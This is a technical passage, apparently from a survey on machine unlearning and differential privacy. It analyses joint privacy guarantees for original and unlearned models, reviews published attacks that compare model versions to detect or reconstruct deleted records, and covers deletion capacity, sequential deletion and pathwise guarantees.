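Cohen and colleagues give an example in which each release is pure noise on its own. Each record is a string of bits, and the learner ignores the data and publishes a random string z. When a person with record x asks for deletion, the unlearner publishes z ⊕ x, which is z with its bits flipped wherever x has a 1. If z = 1011 and x = 0110, it publishes 1101. Anyone who applies ⊕ to the two published strings recovers x, since 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110.

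Each string is uniformly random regardless of the data, so the learner satisfies DP with ε = 0 and the unlearner meets the unlearning definition with ε = δ = 0. Combining a DP learner with a certified unlearner is therefore not enough to protect the pair of outputs. In a variant, the unlearner publishes z ⊕ y, where y is a randomly chosen remaining record, so the deletion exposes the record of someone who did not request it.

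The guarantee fails for the pair because it averages over the learner's randomness. Let W be the original model and W′ the unlearned one. For any event B,

Pr[W′ ∈ B] = the average over w of Pr[W′ ∈ B | W = w],

where w ranges over the original models that the learner might have produced. The unlearning definition constrains only this average. An observer who has the original knows which w the learner produced, so he can use the probabilities for that w alone. Averaged over z, the string z ⊕ x has the same distribution for every x. Once he knows z, there is only one string it can be, and that string depends on x. Adaptive composition avoids the problem by requiring each mechanism's guarantee to hold for every possible earlier output.

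Even full retraining can leak if the company reuses its random seed, as in the example of the hospital's two counts. Suppose the company computes the exact mean of the 999 retained values and adds the old noise z. With s as the sum of all 1,000 values, the two published means differ by

s/1000 − (s − x)/999 = (x − s/1000)/999.

An observer who multiplies this difference by 999 and adds w gets x + z, which is her value with an error of about 0.01.

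### When the two losses add

A guarantee for the pair needs two conditions. First, the learner must be DP for the deleted records, so that A(S) and A(S∖U) are (ε₁, δ₁)-indistinguishable. Second, conditional closeness must hold, meaning that for every original model w, the distribution of W′ given W = w is (ε₂, δ₂)-indistinguishable from some distribution R_w that may depend on w and the retained data but not on the deleted records.

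The reference for the pair is (V, V′), where V comes from training on S∖U and V′ comes from R_V. Under the two conditions, (W, W′) and (V, V′) are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-indistinguishable.

To prove this, take an event B about the pair. For each w, let p(w) be the probability that the pair falls in B given W = w, and let r(w) be the same probability when the second model comes from R_w. Conditional closeness gives p(w) ≤ e^ε₂ · r(w) + δ₂. Since p(w) is at most 1, it is also at most h(w) + δ₂, where h(w) is the smaller of 1 and e^ε₂ · r(w). Averaging over the original model gives

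Pr[(W, W′) ∈ B] ≤ average of h(W) + δ₂

≤ e^ε₁ · (average of h(V)) + δ₁ + δ₂

≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) · Pr[(V, V′) ∈ B] + δ₁ + δ₂.

The middle step uses the DP inequality for averages of functions with values between 0 and 1, the extension that Le Ny and Pappas used for random maps. Swapping the two pairs gives the other direction.

Each condition can hold without the other. The random-string learner is perfectly private, but its unlearner violates conditional closeness. In the example of the curator's two exact sums, conditional closeness holds perfectly because the second sum depends only on retained data, but the first sum has no DP guarantee.

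If the learning algorithm is not differentially private, no unlearning algorithm can make up for it. The observer sees both the original model and the unlearned one, and ignoring the second is post-processing, so any guarantee for the pair also applies to the original alone. If the company has published the original without noise, which Sekhari and colleagues' definition allows, noise added at deletion cannot protect the pair.

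Conditional closeness is easiest to achieve when the unlearning algorithm does not use the deleted records. Fine-tuning the original model on the retained data satisfies it with ε₂ = δ₂ = 0, as long as the fine-tuning settings do not depend on the deleted records. An update that subtracts a deleted record's contribution satisfies it only if fresh noise hides the subtraction.

Suppose the company in the running example retrains on the 999 retained values with fresh noise. Given w, the new mean does not depend on x, so the joint loss for the person who left stays at μ = 0.1. An observer who knows the retained values could generate the new mean themselves. The table gives the joint μ for each option, counting w as the first release.

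| Second release | Person who left | Person who stayed | Noise in second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction rule, w′ | No guarantee | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Subtraction rule plus fresh noise | At most 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Retraining with fresh noise | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| Retraining with the old noise | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.010 |
| The same w again | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Fresh retraining protects the person who left but somewhat weakens everyone else's privacy. The remaining people's values enter two means with independent noise, so their joint μ is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The subtraction rule exposes the person who left, but the others lose no protection because it doesn't use their values.

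Cohen and colleagues defend a similar rule for noisy sums. They argue that Alice may knowingly accept a risk to herself, but that her deletion should not expose people who stay. Deletion can expose them when the curator publishes exact medians. For example, the median of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.4. If the person with 0.9 leaves and the curator publishes the lower of the two middle values, everyone sees 0.2, the value of someone who stayed.

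### Attacks that compare two versions

These leaks also occur in trained models. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who can query the model from before and after a deletion and see each version's confidence in every class. The attacker uses his own data to train 20 imitations of the original model on 5,000 records each. For each imitation, he also trains 100 versions with one record removed. He then uses these models to train a classifier that distinguishes deleted records from records that were never used.

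Chen and colleagues compared this with a standard attack on the original model alone, using full retraining as the unlearning method. The scores below are the probability that an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unused one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and data | Original alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult (incomes) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.49 | 0.98 |
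| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Retraining with fresh randomness satisfies conditional closeness, so the leak comes from original models trained without DP. The standard attack found almost nothing in some of these models because the attacker did not know the other training records. With the retrained model, the attacker could see how the model behaves without the target record, which made up for much of that missing information.

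Deleting several records together made the attack harder. For logistic regression, the score fell from 0.97 for a single deletion to 0.84 when the company removed ten records at once. Scores for records that stayed in the data were below 0.6.

When Chen and colleagues trained both logistic regression models with DP, the score fell from about 0.97 to about 0.52 at ε = 4.64, and to about 0.5 at ε = 0.7. In *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence that stops one attack may not stop them all. They define these attacks formally and show that DP with strong parameters prevents every attack of this kind, although it requires more data and computing time.

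They also show that exact retraining can reveal a record's content as well as its presence. An attacker who queries both versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random bit strings can recover almost all of the deleted string. With simple language models based on counts of two or three consecutive words, the attacker can recover a deleted sentence completely.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, reconstructed images deleted from neural networks. Their attacker is a server that hosts the models from before and after unlearning and subtracts one set of parameters from the other. If the unlearner removed an image with a single gradient step, the difference points along that image's gradient. The server then searches for an image whose gradient has the same direction.

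Many of the recovered images were recognisable. After full retraining, they were usually unrecognisable because random differences between training runs obscured the effect of one image. Some were still recognisable after retraining when the training set contained only a handful of images.

An ordinary user could also infer which class had lost images. Hu and colleagues built ten probe images per class that the original classified with at least 99.9% confidence, then looked for the class whose confidence fell most. They tested each of ten classes, with about 50 training images per class:

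| Share of the class deleted | Correct after a gradient step | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that noise, pruning and fine-tuning can blur the reconstructed images only by greatly reducing accuracy. Their fine-tuning results do not support this, because at one learning rate fine-tuning reached their threshold for a blurred image and raised accuracy by 17%. However, a blurred image shows only that one reconstruction method failed, and fine-tuning does not bound what a better method could recover.

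### Attacks on records that stay

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that classifies records as deleted, retained or never used. The attack takes the confidence that the model assigns to a record's correct label before and after unlearning, and passes both numbers, or their sum and difference, to a small neural network. Deleted records tend to have a larger difference, and never-used records tend to have a smaller sum. The attacker trains the network on imitation models and doesn't need to know the architecture or the unlearning method.

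The attack sorted 80% of records correctly on CIFAR-100, 59% on CINIC-10 and 92.5% on TinyImageNet when the target was a ResNet-18 image classifier and the unlearning method was full retraining. Guessing would sort 33% correctly. The attack was right 74% of the time on a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentences, after the researchers had removed 2% of the sentences and retrained.

The attack was often less accurate after approximate unlearning. With gradient ascent, for example, its accuracy on TinyImageNet fell to 83%. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to approximate methods leaving traces of the deleted records, which makes those records look more like retained ones. The lower accuracy therefore does not mean that gradient ascent unlearns better.

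They also report that retained records become easier to identify after unlearning. An older attack that uses one model at a time correctly labelled 72% of retained TinyImageNet records as training data before retraining and 86% afterwards. The new attack, which uses the models from both before and after retraining, reached 95%.

These percentages are weak evidence that deletion exposed the retained records. They count only correct detections, so an attack that labeled more records "used" would score higher even if it raised more false alarms. Retraining on slightly fewer records should also give a model much like the original, so some of the increase may come from differences in training. Fu and colleagues instead suggest that the model fits the retained records more closely after the deletion.

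The results for defences are clearer. The table shows a small network on CIFAR-10 with full retraining:

| Defence | Records sorted correctly | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% |
| Labels only, no confidences | 53% | 68% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% |
| DP, ε = 5 | 35% | 50% |
| DP, ε = 2 | 34% | 47% |

Fu and colleagues prefer dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, because it reduces accuracy less than DP, but only DP comes with a guarantee against other attacks. They trained both the original and unlearned models with DP. If the noise in the two models is independent, a deleted record keeps the stated ε even when both models are public, because only the original model used it. A retained record was used in both models, so its ε can rise to 2ε under basic composition.

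### Training with DP and leaving the model unchanged

A company can train with DP and release the same model again after each deletion request, so that comparing the two releases reveals nothing new. If the learner A is (ε, δ)-DP for groups of m records, then A(S) and A(S∖U) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every request U of up to m records. A lazy unlearner, which never changes the model, therefore satisfies the unlearning definition for these requests.

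The company has to choose m before training because hiding a larger group takes more noise. The limit m applies to the total number of deletions since the last training run. Deletion capacity is the largest m for which the expected excess risk, the gap between the model's average loss on new data and the best achievable, stays below a chosen level α.

Huang and Canonne prove matching upper and lower bounds on the deletion capacity of this approach. For convex losses that change at a bounded rate, a model with d parameters trained on n records can handle about

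m = nεα / √(d · ln(1/δ))

deletions, up to a constant factor that depends on the loss. With n = 10^6, d = 100, ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and α = 0.01, the numerator is 10,000 and the denominator is √(100 × 13.8) ≈ 37.2. This gives about 270 deletions, or 0.027% of the records. With 10,000 parameters, or with ε = 0.1, the capacity falls to about 27.

The proof that this many deletions are possible starts from a private form of stochastic gradient descent. Its excess risk is at most a constant times

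1/√n + √d/(μn).

(Huang and Canonne use zero-concentrated DP, a variant based on Rényi divergence, in which one parameter plays the role of μ here.) The first term is the error from having only n records, and the second comes from the noise. A group of m has parameter mμ, which must be about ε/√ln(1/δ) to give the group an (ε, δ) guarantee. Substituting this value of μ turns the second term into

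m√(d · ln(1/δ)) / (εn).

Setting this equal to α gives the formula for m. In the example, the first term is only 0.001, so the noise accounts for most of the permitted excess risk.

The proof that DP learners cannot do much better uses a problem that requires an accurate estimate of a mean in d dimensions. It starts with a learner that protects groups of m among n records, and runs it on data from only n/m people, with each person's record copied m times. Replacing one person changes m records, which is a group the learner protects, so the learner is DP for each person. The mean stays the same because every record is copied the same number of times.

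Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman had already proved that a DP estimate of such a mean from N people has an error of at least about √(d · ln(1/δ))/(Nε). With N = n/m, this equals the noise term above, so no such learner can handle more than about m deletions at the same error.

Huang and Canonne state this upper bound for every unlearner that stores no statistics, but their proof covers only learners that are DP for groups of m records. The broader claim can't hold as stated, because the definition does not limit the precision of the parameters. A learner could encode the whole dataset in the later decimal places of its parameters, and the unlearner could read it back and retrain exactly. The narrower result is still the relevant one when the original model is public, because a joint guarantee for groups of m records requires a learner that is DP for those groups.

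For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, √α replaces α in the formula. With the same figures, the capacity is then about 2,700 deletions. When δ = 0, the bounds for general convex losses show only that the capacity in the example is between 1 and 100, ignoring constants.

### Whether an unchanged model honours the request

A person who asks for deletion may not be satisfied to hear that the company has not changed the model. Huang and Canonne reply that the company already accepted lower accuracy during training in exchange for the guarantee, so the unlearning comes "for free". They want to establish how many deletions a company that needs DP anyway can handle without giving up anything more. They do not recommend DP to companies that need only unlearning.

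The reply is stronger than ε = 1 suggests, because that guarantee covers a group of 270 people. If the learner satisfies Gaussian DP, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6 for the group correspond to μ of about 0.24, or about 0.0009 for one person. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate could detect her record at most 5.01% of the time. Training without her record would have produced the same model with almost the same probability, so updating the model could achieve very little. The company still has to delete her record from its database, because DP doesn't protect stored data from theft.

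In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion using a stricter definition. It requires that an observer with the original model, the training data and the deleted records do only negligibly better than guessing at telling the unlearned model from a retrained one. They prove that DP-based methods can meet this standard only if the model becomes no more useful than an untrained one.

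An unchanged model fails the test of Brimhall and colleagues because the observer can see that it is identical to the original. The joint guarantee instead compares the two models with two identical copies of a model trained without the deleted records. The observer learns nothing about those records from seeing that the company did nothing. Brimhall and colleagues' definition is better for someone who wants proof that the company acted, while the joint guarantee is enough for someone who wants to keep her record secret.

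The loss of accuracy is a more serious objection. DP training reduced the small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 68% to 50% even at ε = 5, and the guarantee covers only one record at a time. The formula for deletion capacity does not apply directly to neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but with 100 million parameters and the other figures unchanged, it would give a capacity of less than one deletion.

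### Withdrawing the original model

A company could instead withdraw the original model and rely on the ordinary unlearning guarantee for the replacement. This works only if no observer has kept the original or anything computed from it. That assumption is reasonable if the company handles the deletion before first publishing a model, or if it has used the original only internally and then destroys it.

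Unlearning fails for models with downloadable weights. The company can remove the file from its website, but it cannot delete other people's copies or check that they have deleted them, and a single surviving copy is enough to keep the original model available.

Withdrawing the original model is more effective if people could only query it, though Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can store its answers. Their attack requires the original model's answer for the target record, so the attacker must have queried that record before the withdrawal. Someone who downloaded the weights can still choose a target years later.

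Limiting what the model returns can also help. For logistic regression, the attack still scored about 0.95 when the model returned only its highest confidence value, but 0.55 or less when it returned only the predicted label. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers can partly reconstruct confidence values from labels, so the attack may still work.

A company that plans to release weights therefore has to decide whether to use DP before the first release, because it can add noise only to later versions, not to the copies people already have.

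## Deleting data from the same model several times

Suppose a company withdraws each version of its model when it publishes the next, so outsiders see only the latest one. People keep asking for deletions, and the company usually updates its current model instead of retraining from scratch. Each update then starts from an approximation of a retrained model, so the errors can build up.

Huang and Canonne bound this build-up for lazy unlearners, which return the model unchanged when asked to delete nothing. Take a lazy unlearner that uses no stored statistics and is (ε, δ)-unlearning for requests of up to m records. It processes k requests one after another, with no record in two requests and at most m records in total. Their chaining theorem says that the final model satisfies (ε′, δ′)-unlearning with

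ε′ = kε and δ′ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The reference is a model trained without any of the deleted records. Ten deletions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6 each give an ε′ of 1 and a δ′ of about 1.6 × 10^−5, the same values that group privacy gives for ten records.

### Proof

Let S_j be the data that remain after j requests, W_j the model after j updates, and R_j = A(S_j) the retrained model. The claim is that, for every event B,

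Pr[W_j ∈ B] ≤ e^(jε) · Pr[R_j ∈ B] + δ_j, where δ_j = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((j−1)ε)).

For one request, the definition compares Ā(U₁, A(S)) with Ā(∅, A(S₁)). Laziness makes the second equal to R₁, so the claim holds for j = 1.

Now suppose it holds after j requests. The next update applies the map Ā(U_{j+1}, ·) to W_j. By post-processing, the bound still holds when the same map acts on both W_j and R_j:

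Pr[W_{j+1} ∈ B] ≤ e^(jε) · Pr[Ā(U_{j+1}, R_j) ∈ B] + δ_j

≤ e^(jε) · (e^ε · Pr[R_{j+1} ∈ B] + δ) + δ_j

= e^((j+1)ε) · Pr[R_{j+1} ∈ B] + δ_{j+1}.

The second line uses the guarantee for a single request, which applies because R_j comes straight from the learner. Without laziness, the bound after j requests would concern Ā(∅, R_j) instead, and the definition promises nothing about deleting from that model. (The printed proof covers only this direction of the inequality. The other direction works the same way and gives the same total.)

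The noisy mean is a case where the losses add up like this. After ten uses of the subtraction rule, the old noise is 1000/990 times its original size. At ε = 0, this requires a δ of about 0.0049, ten times the value for one deletion. The square-root saving of advanced composition doesn't apply, because every update enlarges the same draw of noise.

In other cases the theorem gives a looser bound than necessary. If a model is trained with DP for groups of m records and left unchanged, ε stays the same no matter how many separate deletion requests arrive, as long as they cover at most m records in total.

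### Conditions that are easy to miss

Sekhari and colleagues state their definition for datasets of a fixed size n, but the second deletion starts from fewer than n records. The guarantee must therefore hold at every size the dataset passes through. For the noisy mean at ε = 0, δ is about 0.0005 for a deletion from 1,000 records and about 0.005 for a deletion from 100.

The proof only requires each request to delete at most m records. The limit on the total number of deletions matters for accuracy, because deletion capacity counts all the records removed since the last training run.

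The ban on stored statistics prevents a more serious failure. Suppose the company stores the exact sum of all 1,000 values. To delete a person, it subtracts her value from the sum, divides by the number of people left and adds fresh noise. For one deletion, this matches retraining with ε = δ = 0. If the company forgets to update the stored sum, the second deletion brings the first person's value back into the mean. This shifts the mean by up to 0.001 and, at ε = 0, raises δ to about 0.04.

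Updating the sum after every deletion solves the problem. The theorem can be extended to such cases only if the model and the stored statistics are jointly indistinguishable from what training on the retained data would have produced. The deletion requests must also not depend on earlier releases. Requests that do would need a separate analysis.

Huang and Canonne call laziness natural and write that Sekhari and colleagues' algorithms have this property. Laziness can't hold when the learner is noise-free and the unlearner adds the noise. Such an unlearner has to add noise even for an empty request. Otherwise, the reference would be a single fixed model, which the unlearner's noisy output would almost never match. The chaining theorem therefore doesn't cover repeated deletions with this design.

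### Going back to the original model

The company could keep the original model and redo all deletions so far as one batch, instead of building on the last update. The latest model then has a single ε, as long as the batch stays within m records.

To do this, the company has to keep a model it trained on the deleted data. It also needs the deleted records, or something computed from them, because the unlearner takes them as input each time. Someone who asked for deletion may reasonably object to both.

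A large batch can also be harder to delete accurately. The removal method of Guo and colleagues computes the second derivatives of the loss only once per batch. Its worst-case error bound grows with the square of the batch size, so the bound for deleting ten records at once is about ten times the total for deleting them one at a time.

### Keeping a hidden state

A less drastic option, used in *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), is to keep a noise-free copy of the latest model and publish a noisy one. The learner and unlearner both use ordinary gradient descent, and a publishing step adds fresh Gaussian noise. The next update starts from the noise-free copy, which is hidden state.

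Their method avoids the growth in ε for smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single best model. Let D be the furthest that one deletion can move this best model. Suppose the gradient steps in each update multiply the distance to the best model by a factor r below 1. If the hidden model is at distance e before a request, its distance after the update is at most r(e + D). A distance of up to

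rD/(1 − r)

therefore never grows beyond that value, however many requests follow. With r = 0.1 it is about 0.11D. The retrained model is at least as close to the best model, so the noise has to hide a gap of at most 0.22D, whether this is the first deletion or the thousandth. (Neel and colleagues also allow new records to arrive, and assume that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size.)

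The chaining theorem can't give such a result because it assumes nothing about how the unlearner works. Here each update also corrects most of the error left by earlier ones.

The drawback is that the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden copy. That copy may contain a small trace of a deleted record with no noise to mask it, which can be enough to reveal the record, as in the linear regression example. Neel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company's security.

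They call unlearning "perfect" when the method keeps only the published model. Each update must then also undo the noise from the last release, which takes more gradient steps. The number of extra steps grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of requests, so it hardly changes over time. For convex losses that are not strongly convex, they add a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex, but their guarantee then requires hidden state.

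Newton steps, which use second derivatives, show the same tradeoff. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* studies models whose parameter count grows in proportion to the number of records. When only the latest model matters, one Newton step per deletion is enough with hidden state, and two without it, even if the company eventually deletes a fixed share of the dataset.

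### A budget for accumulated error

Guo and colleagues add all the noise during training and then track how much of it the deletions have used up. They add a random linear term b · w to the loss, where w is the list of parameters and b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Exact retraining would end where the gradient of this loss is zero, while a Newton step for a deletion ends where the gradient is a small vector u. The resulting model is exactly what retraining would have given with b − u in place of b, so the randomness of b can hide u.

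Over several deletions these leftover gradients add up, and their total length is at most the sum of the separate lengths. The guarantee holds as long as this sum stays below

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−4, the budget is about 0.23σ. The company adds an upper bound for each deletion to a running total and retrains with a new b once the total exceeds the budget. Until then, ε stays at its stated value. A larger σ allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate.

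One test used a million photographs of scenes to train linear classifiers on features from a network that was treated as public. When accuracy was allowed to drop from 88.6% to 83.3%, the classifiers could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

Deleting unusual records uses up more of the budget. Among handwritten digits, the deletions that used the most were of oddly shaped 3s and 8s. If outsiders can see when the company retrains, an early retraining suggests that people with unusual records have had their data deleted. The guarantee for the model does not cover what the timing reveals.

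| Starting point for each update | Guarantee after k requests | What the company keeps besides the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model, lazy unlearner | kε | The latest model |
| Original model, all deletions redone | ε | The original model and the deleted records |
| Noise-free copy | ε | The noise-free copy |
| Latest noisy release | ε, with more steps per update | The latest release |
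| Latest model, gradient budget | ε until the budget runs out | The latest model and the running total |

The third and fourth rows hold for strongly convex losses.

### Judging everything the system stores

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a definition that covers hidden state. It considers an attacker who obtains everything the company stores after a deletion, including the model, any records and any statistics. In return, it doesn't require the result to match retraining on all the remaining data. For every dataset S there must be a subset S′, chosen before any requests arrive, such that the whole stored state after deleting U is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the state after training on S′∖U.

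Suppose a company averages the values of the first 100 people to sign up and discards all other records. When one of the 100 asks for deletion, the company removes her record and publishes the average of the other 99. Retraining on the original data without her record would include the 101st person, whose record the company no longer has. The new average therefore fails the ordinary definition, although nothing the company stores depends on the deleted value. Under the new definition, S′ is the first 100 people and the deletion is exact. Later deletions are also exact, so no error builds up, but each one leaves fewer people in the average.

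Support vector machines are a more realistic example. These classifiers depend only on the few training records closest to the boundary between two classes, so the company can discard the rest. Lu and colleagues also give an exact method for linear classifiers that stores only a small part of a large dataset. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors proved in 2025 that, under the ordinary definition, exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the whole dataset.

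To justify the weaker reference, Lu and colleagues claim to prove that S′∖U reveals no more about the deleted records than S∖U does, but this is false in general. Suppose a charity receives four donations, stores only the two largest, 900 and 700, and discards 400 and 200. The donor who gave 900 asks for deletion, so the charity now stores only 700. This meets the new definition exactly, with S′ consisting of the two largest donations. But a charity that had never received the 900 would now be storing 700 and 400. An observer who knows the other three donations can therefore tell that the deleted one was above 400, even if the donors chose their amounts independently.

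The proof wrongly treats the division into stored and discarded records as part of the retained data, when that division can depend on the deleted record. The definition is safe for the first 100 people to sign up because their values did not affect which records the company kept. It is less safe for support vector machines, where a deleted record may have determined which others the company kept.

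### One reference for all deletions, or one for each request

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) changes the reference in another way. The definitions behind the chaining theorem and *Descent-to-Delete* compare the latest model with one trained without any of the deleted records, which Benarroch and colleagues call the cumulative-deletion reference. This reference moves further from the original dataset with every request, so a method may need more noise or more computing time as requests accumulate.

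Their alternative, the counterfactual reference, is a separate imaginary run for each request. To judge Alice's deletion, they compare the actual model with one from a run that never included her records. In that run, the company still trains on everyone else's data and processes earlier deletions exactly as it did in reality. When Alice's request arrives, the company makes an update of the same size but removes nothing.

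Suppose the company leaves the noisy mean unchanged after 25 people have asked for deletion. Under the cumulative reference, the noise must hide all 25 at once, so μ = 2.5. Under the counterfactual reference, each person has her own guarantee of μ = 0.1.

These guarantees do not weaken as more requests arrive. After Alice's deletion, the actual and imaginary runs use the same data and the same updates. All later processing therefore applies the same random map to both models, so the post-processing theorem preserves her ε and δ. Benarroch and colleagues call this persistence. It requires that the company keep no hidden state, because a later update could otherwise use a trace of her records that is missing from the imaginary run. It also requires that later requests not depend on the released models.

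The separate guarantees do not combine into one guarantee for everyone who has left. Alice's reference run includes Bob's data until he leaves, and vice versa, so neither run produces a model that never used data from either of them. For the unchanged mean, an observer who accepts 5% false alarms can detect the presence of any one person at most 6.1% of the time, but may detect the presence of the whole group of 25 about 80% of the time.

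### When requests depend on each other

The counterfactual reference makes sense only if the other requests would have been the same without Alice's data. If Bob leaves because Alice's records were in the dataset, he would have stayed in the run without her. His request alone then reveals that her records were there, regardless of the model. Many people can leave after the same news story without causing this problem, provided each would have left whether or not the others had been in the data.

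When requests depend on each other, the company must treat them as one group. For requests that arrive at different times, Benarroch and colleagues give a joint guarantee that needs more noise. For a long series of equal requests that all depend on each other, their formula gives about 1.6 times as much noise with 51 gradient steps per request, and about 11 times as much with five.

They tested what happens when a company ignores this rule. Their target was a user with 16 copies of one mislabelled image, chosen to be close to the worst case. They ran the whole process 1,024 times with this user's images and 1,024 times without them, then tried to tell the final models apart. The certified level was μ = 0.30.

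| How the company deleted the 16 images | Measured μ |
|---|---|
| One request | 0.15 |
| Two separate requests | 0.36 |
| Four separate requests | 0.56 |
| Eight separate requests | 0.91 |

At a 5% false alarm rate, μ = 0.30 allows a detection rate of at most 8.9%, whereas μ = 0.91 corresponds to about 23%. Each of the eight requests had a valid certificate, but the user's data as a whole did not have the protection that the certificates seemed to imply. For an ordinary user with 101 images, the measured μ never exceeded 0.14, so the risk is greatest for people with unusual data.

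A company can easily merge deletion requests from a single account. But the certificate depends on whether one customer's departure caused another's, which the company often cannot tell.

### Results on handwritten digits

The method that Benarroch and colleagues built on this reference runs a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retained data after each request. The noise depends on the size of the group being deleted, and its upper limit doesn't depend on the number of earlier requests. Each gradient step shrinks the difference between the actual and imaginary runs, so a group's influence is bounded no matter how long the group stayed in the data. Noise left over from earlier updates also helps hide that influence.

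The experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits labelled by writer. The training set had 279,306 images from 2,480 writers, and the model was a logistic regression on features from a fixed public network. Each of 100 requests deleted all the images from one randomly chosen writer, at ε = 0.5. The table gives accuracy on new writers, both averaged over the requests and for the request with the lowest accuracy.

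| Method | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy | Gradient steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 88.3% (after the last request) | – | 200 |
| Counterfactual method | 87.4% | 86.6% | 51 |
| Counterfactual method | 83.6% | 80.3% | 15 |
| Counterfactual method | 81.0% | 77.4% | 5 |
| DP training, at most 34 images per writer | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |
| DP training, protecting the largest writer | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |

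Counting the leftover noise matters most when there are few steps. Without it, accuracy with five steps would have been 62.1% instead of 81.0%.

The counterfactual method's advantage over DP depends on ε and on how much the groups vary in size. With 51 steps, it was 14 percentage points more accurate than the best DP model at ε = 0.25, but less than one point more accurate at ε = 1. When writers left in organisations of up to three people, the accuracy of DP training that protected the largest organisation fell to about 58%. The counterfactual method's accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% because it added a lot of noise only after a large deletion.

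Benarroch and colleagues also compared how much computation the counterfactual method needs with how much is needed by methods that use the cumulative reference. Over 50 requests, each to delete a single image, all the methods reached about 88.5% accuracy on the requests they processed. The counterfactual method used five steps per request. The version of *Descent-to-Delete* without hidden state needed 339 steps for the first request and 344 for the last. Langevin unlearning needed about 474 more steps with each new request and soon took more computation than full retraining. The other two methods guarantee closeness to a model that never used any of the deleted images, so these figures do not show that the counterfactual method achieves the same result with less computation.

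Exact retraining is also a strong alternative for this model. One gradient step on the full dataset took 23 milliseconds on a laptop, so 200 steps take less than five seconds. A company would have little reason to lose a point of accuracy and accept an independence assumption to save three or four seconds. The time saved would matter for a model that takes weeks to train, but the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have.

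## Publishing every version of an unlearned model

Anyone who downloads each version of a model as the company publishes it has the whole series, even if the company later removes the old versions. The guarantees for repeated deletion in the last section cover only the latest version, so a company that publishes a series needs a guarantee for all the versions together.

### Pointwise and pathwise guarantees

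Let W_k be the model that a company publishes after the k-th of T deletions, and let R_k be the model it would have published if it had retrained each time. A pointwise guarantee requires W_k and R_k to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for each k separately. A pathwise guarantee requires the whole list (W₁, …, W_T) to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the whole list (R₁, …, R_T). *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* uses these terms.

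A pathwise guarantee implies a pointwise one, because ignoring all versions but one is post-processing. The converse is false. Suppose the company with the noisy mean of 1,000 values deletes two people, with values x₁ and x₂, and uses the subtraction rule both times. It publishes w₁ after the first deletion and w₂ after the second. Each version on its own is very close to retraining. At ε = 0, δ is about 0.0005 for w₁ and 0.001 for w₂. But the second update was w₂ = (999w₁ − x₂)/998, so anyone with both versions can compute

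999w₁ − 998w₂ = x₂.

If the company had retrained twice with fresh noise, the same calculation would give x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which is too large to give a useful estimate of a value between 0 and 1. The equation 999w₁ − 998w₂ = x₂ is true with probability 1 after unlearning and probability 0 after retraining, so no pathwise guarantee with δ below 1 can hold.

A pathwise guarantee also depends on how the noise in one retrained version relates to the noise in the next. A company could draw new noise for every version or reuse some from the previous one. Each version alone can have the same distribution either way, but the joint distribution of all the versions differs, so the company has to state which kind of retraining it is comparing its published models with.

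### The grouposition theorem

Huang and Canonne state a theorem, "advanced grouposition", that looks like advanced composition for unlearning. It concerns k lazy unlearners Ā₁, …, Ā_k that share a learner A and store no statistics. Each is (ε, δ)-unlearning. All k process the same request U on the same trained model A(S), and an arbitrary function f combines their outputs. According to the theorem, the combined output is (ε′, δ′)-unlearning for every δ′ > 0, with

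ε′ = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

The running example refutes the theorem. Let Ā₁ be the subtraction rule, which can have the number 1,000 built in because the definition fixes the size of the dataset. Let Ā₂ be the unlearner that does nothing. Both are lazy and satisfy the unlearning definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0088. Ā₂ satisfies it because the noisy mean is already differentially private. Let f return 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

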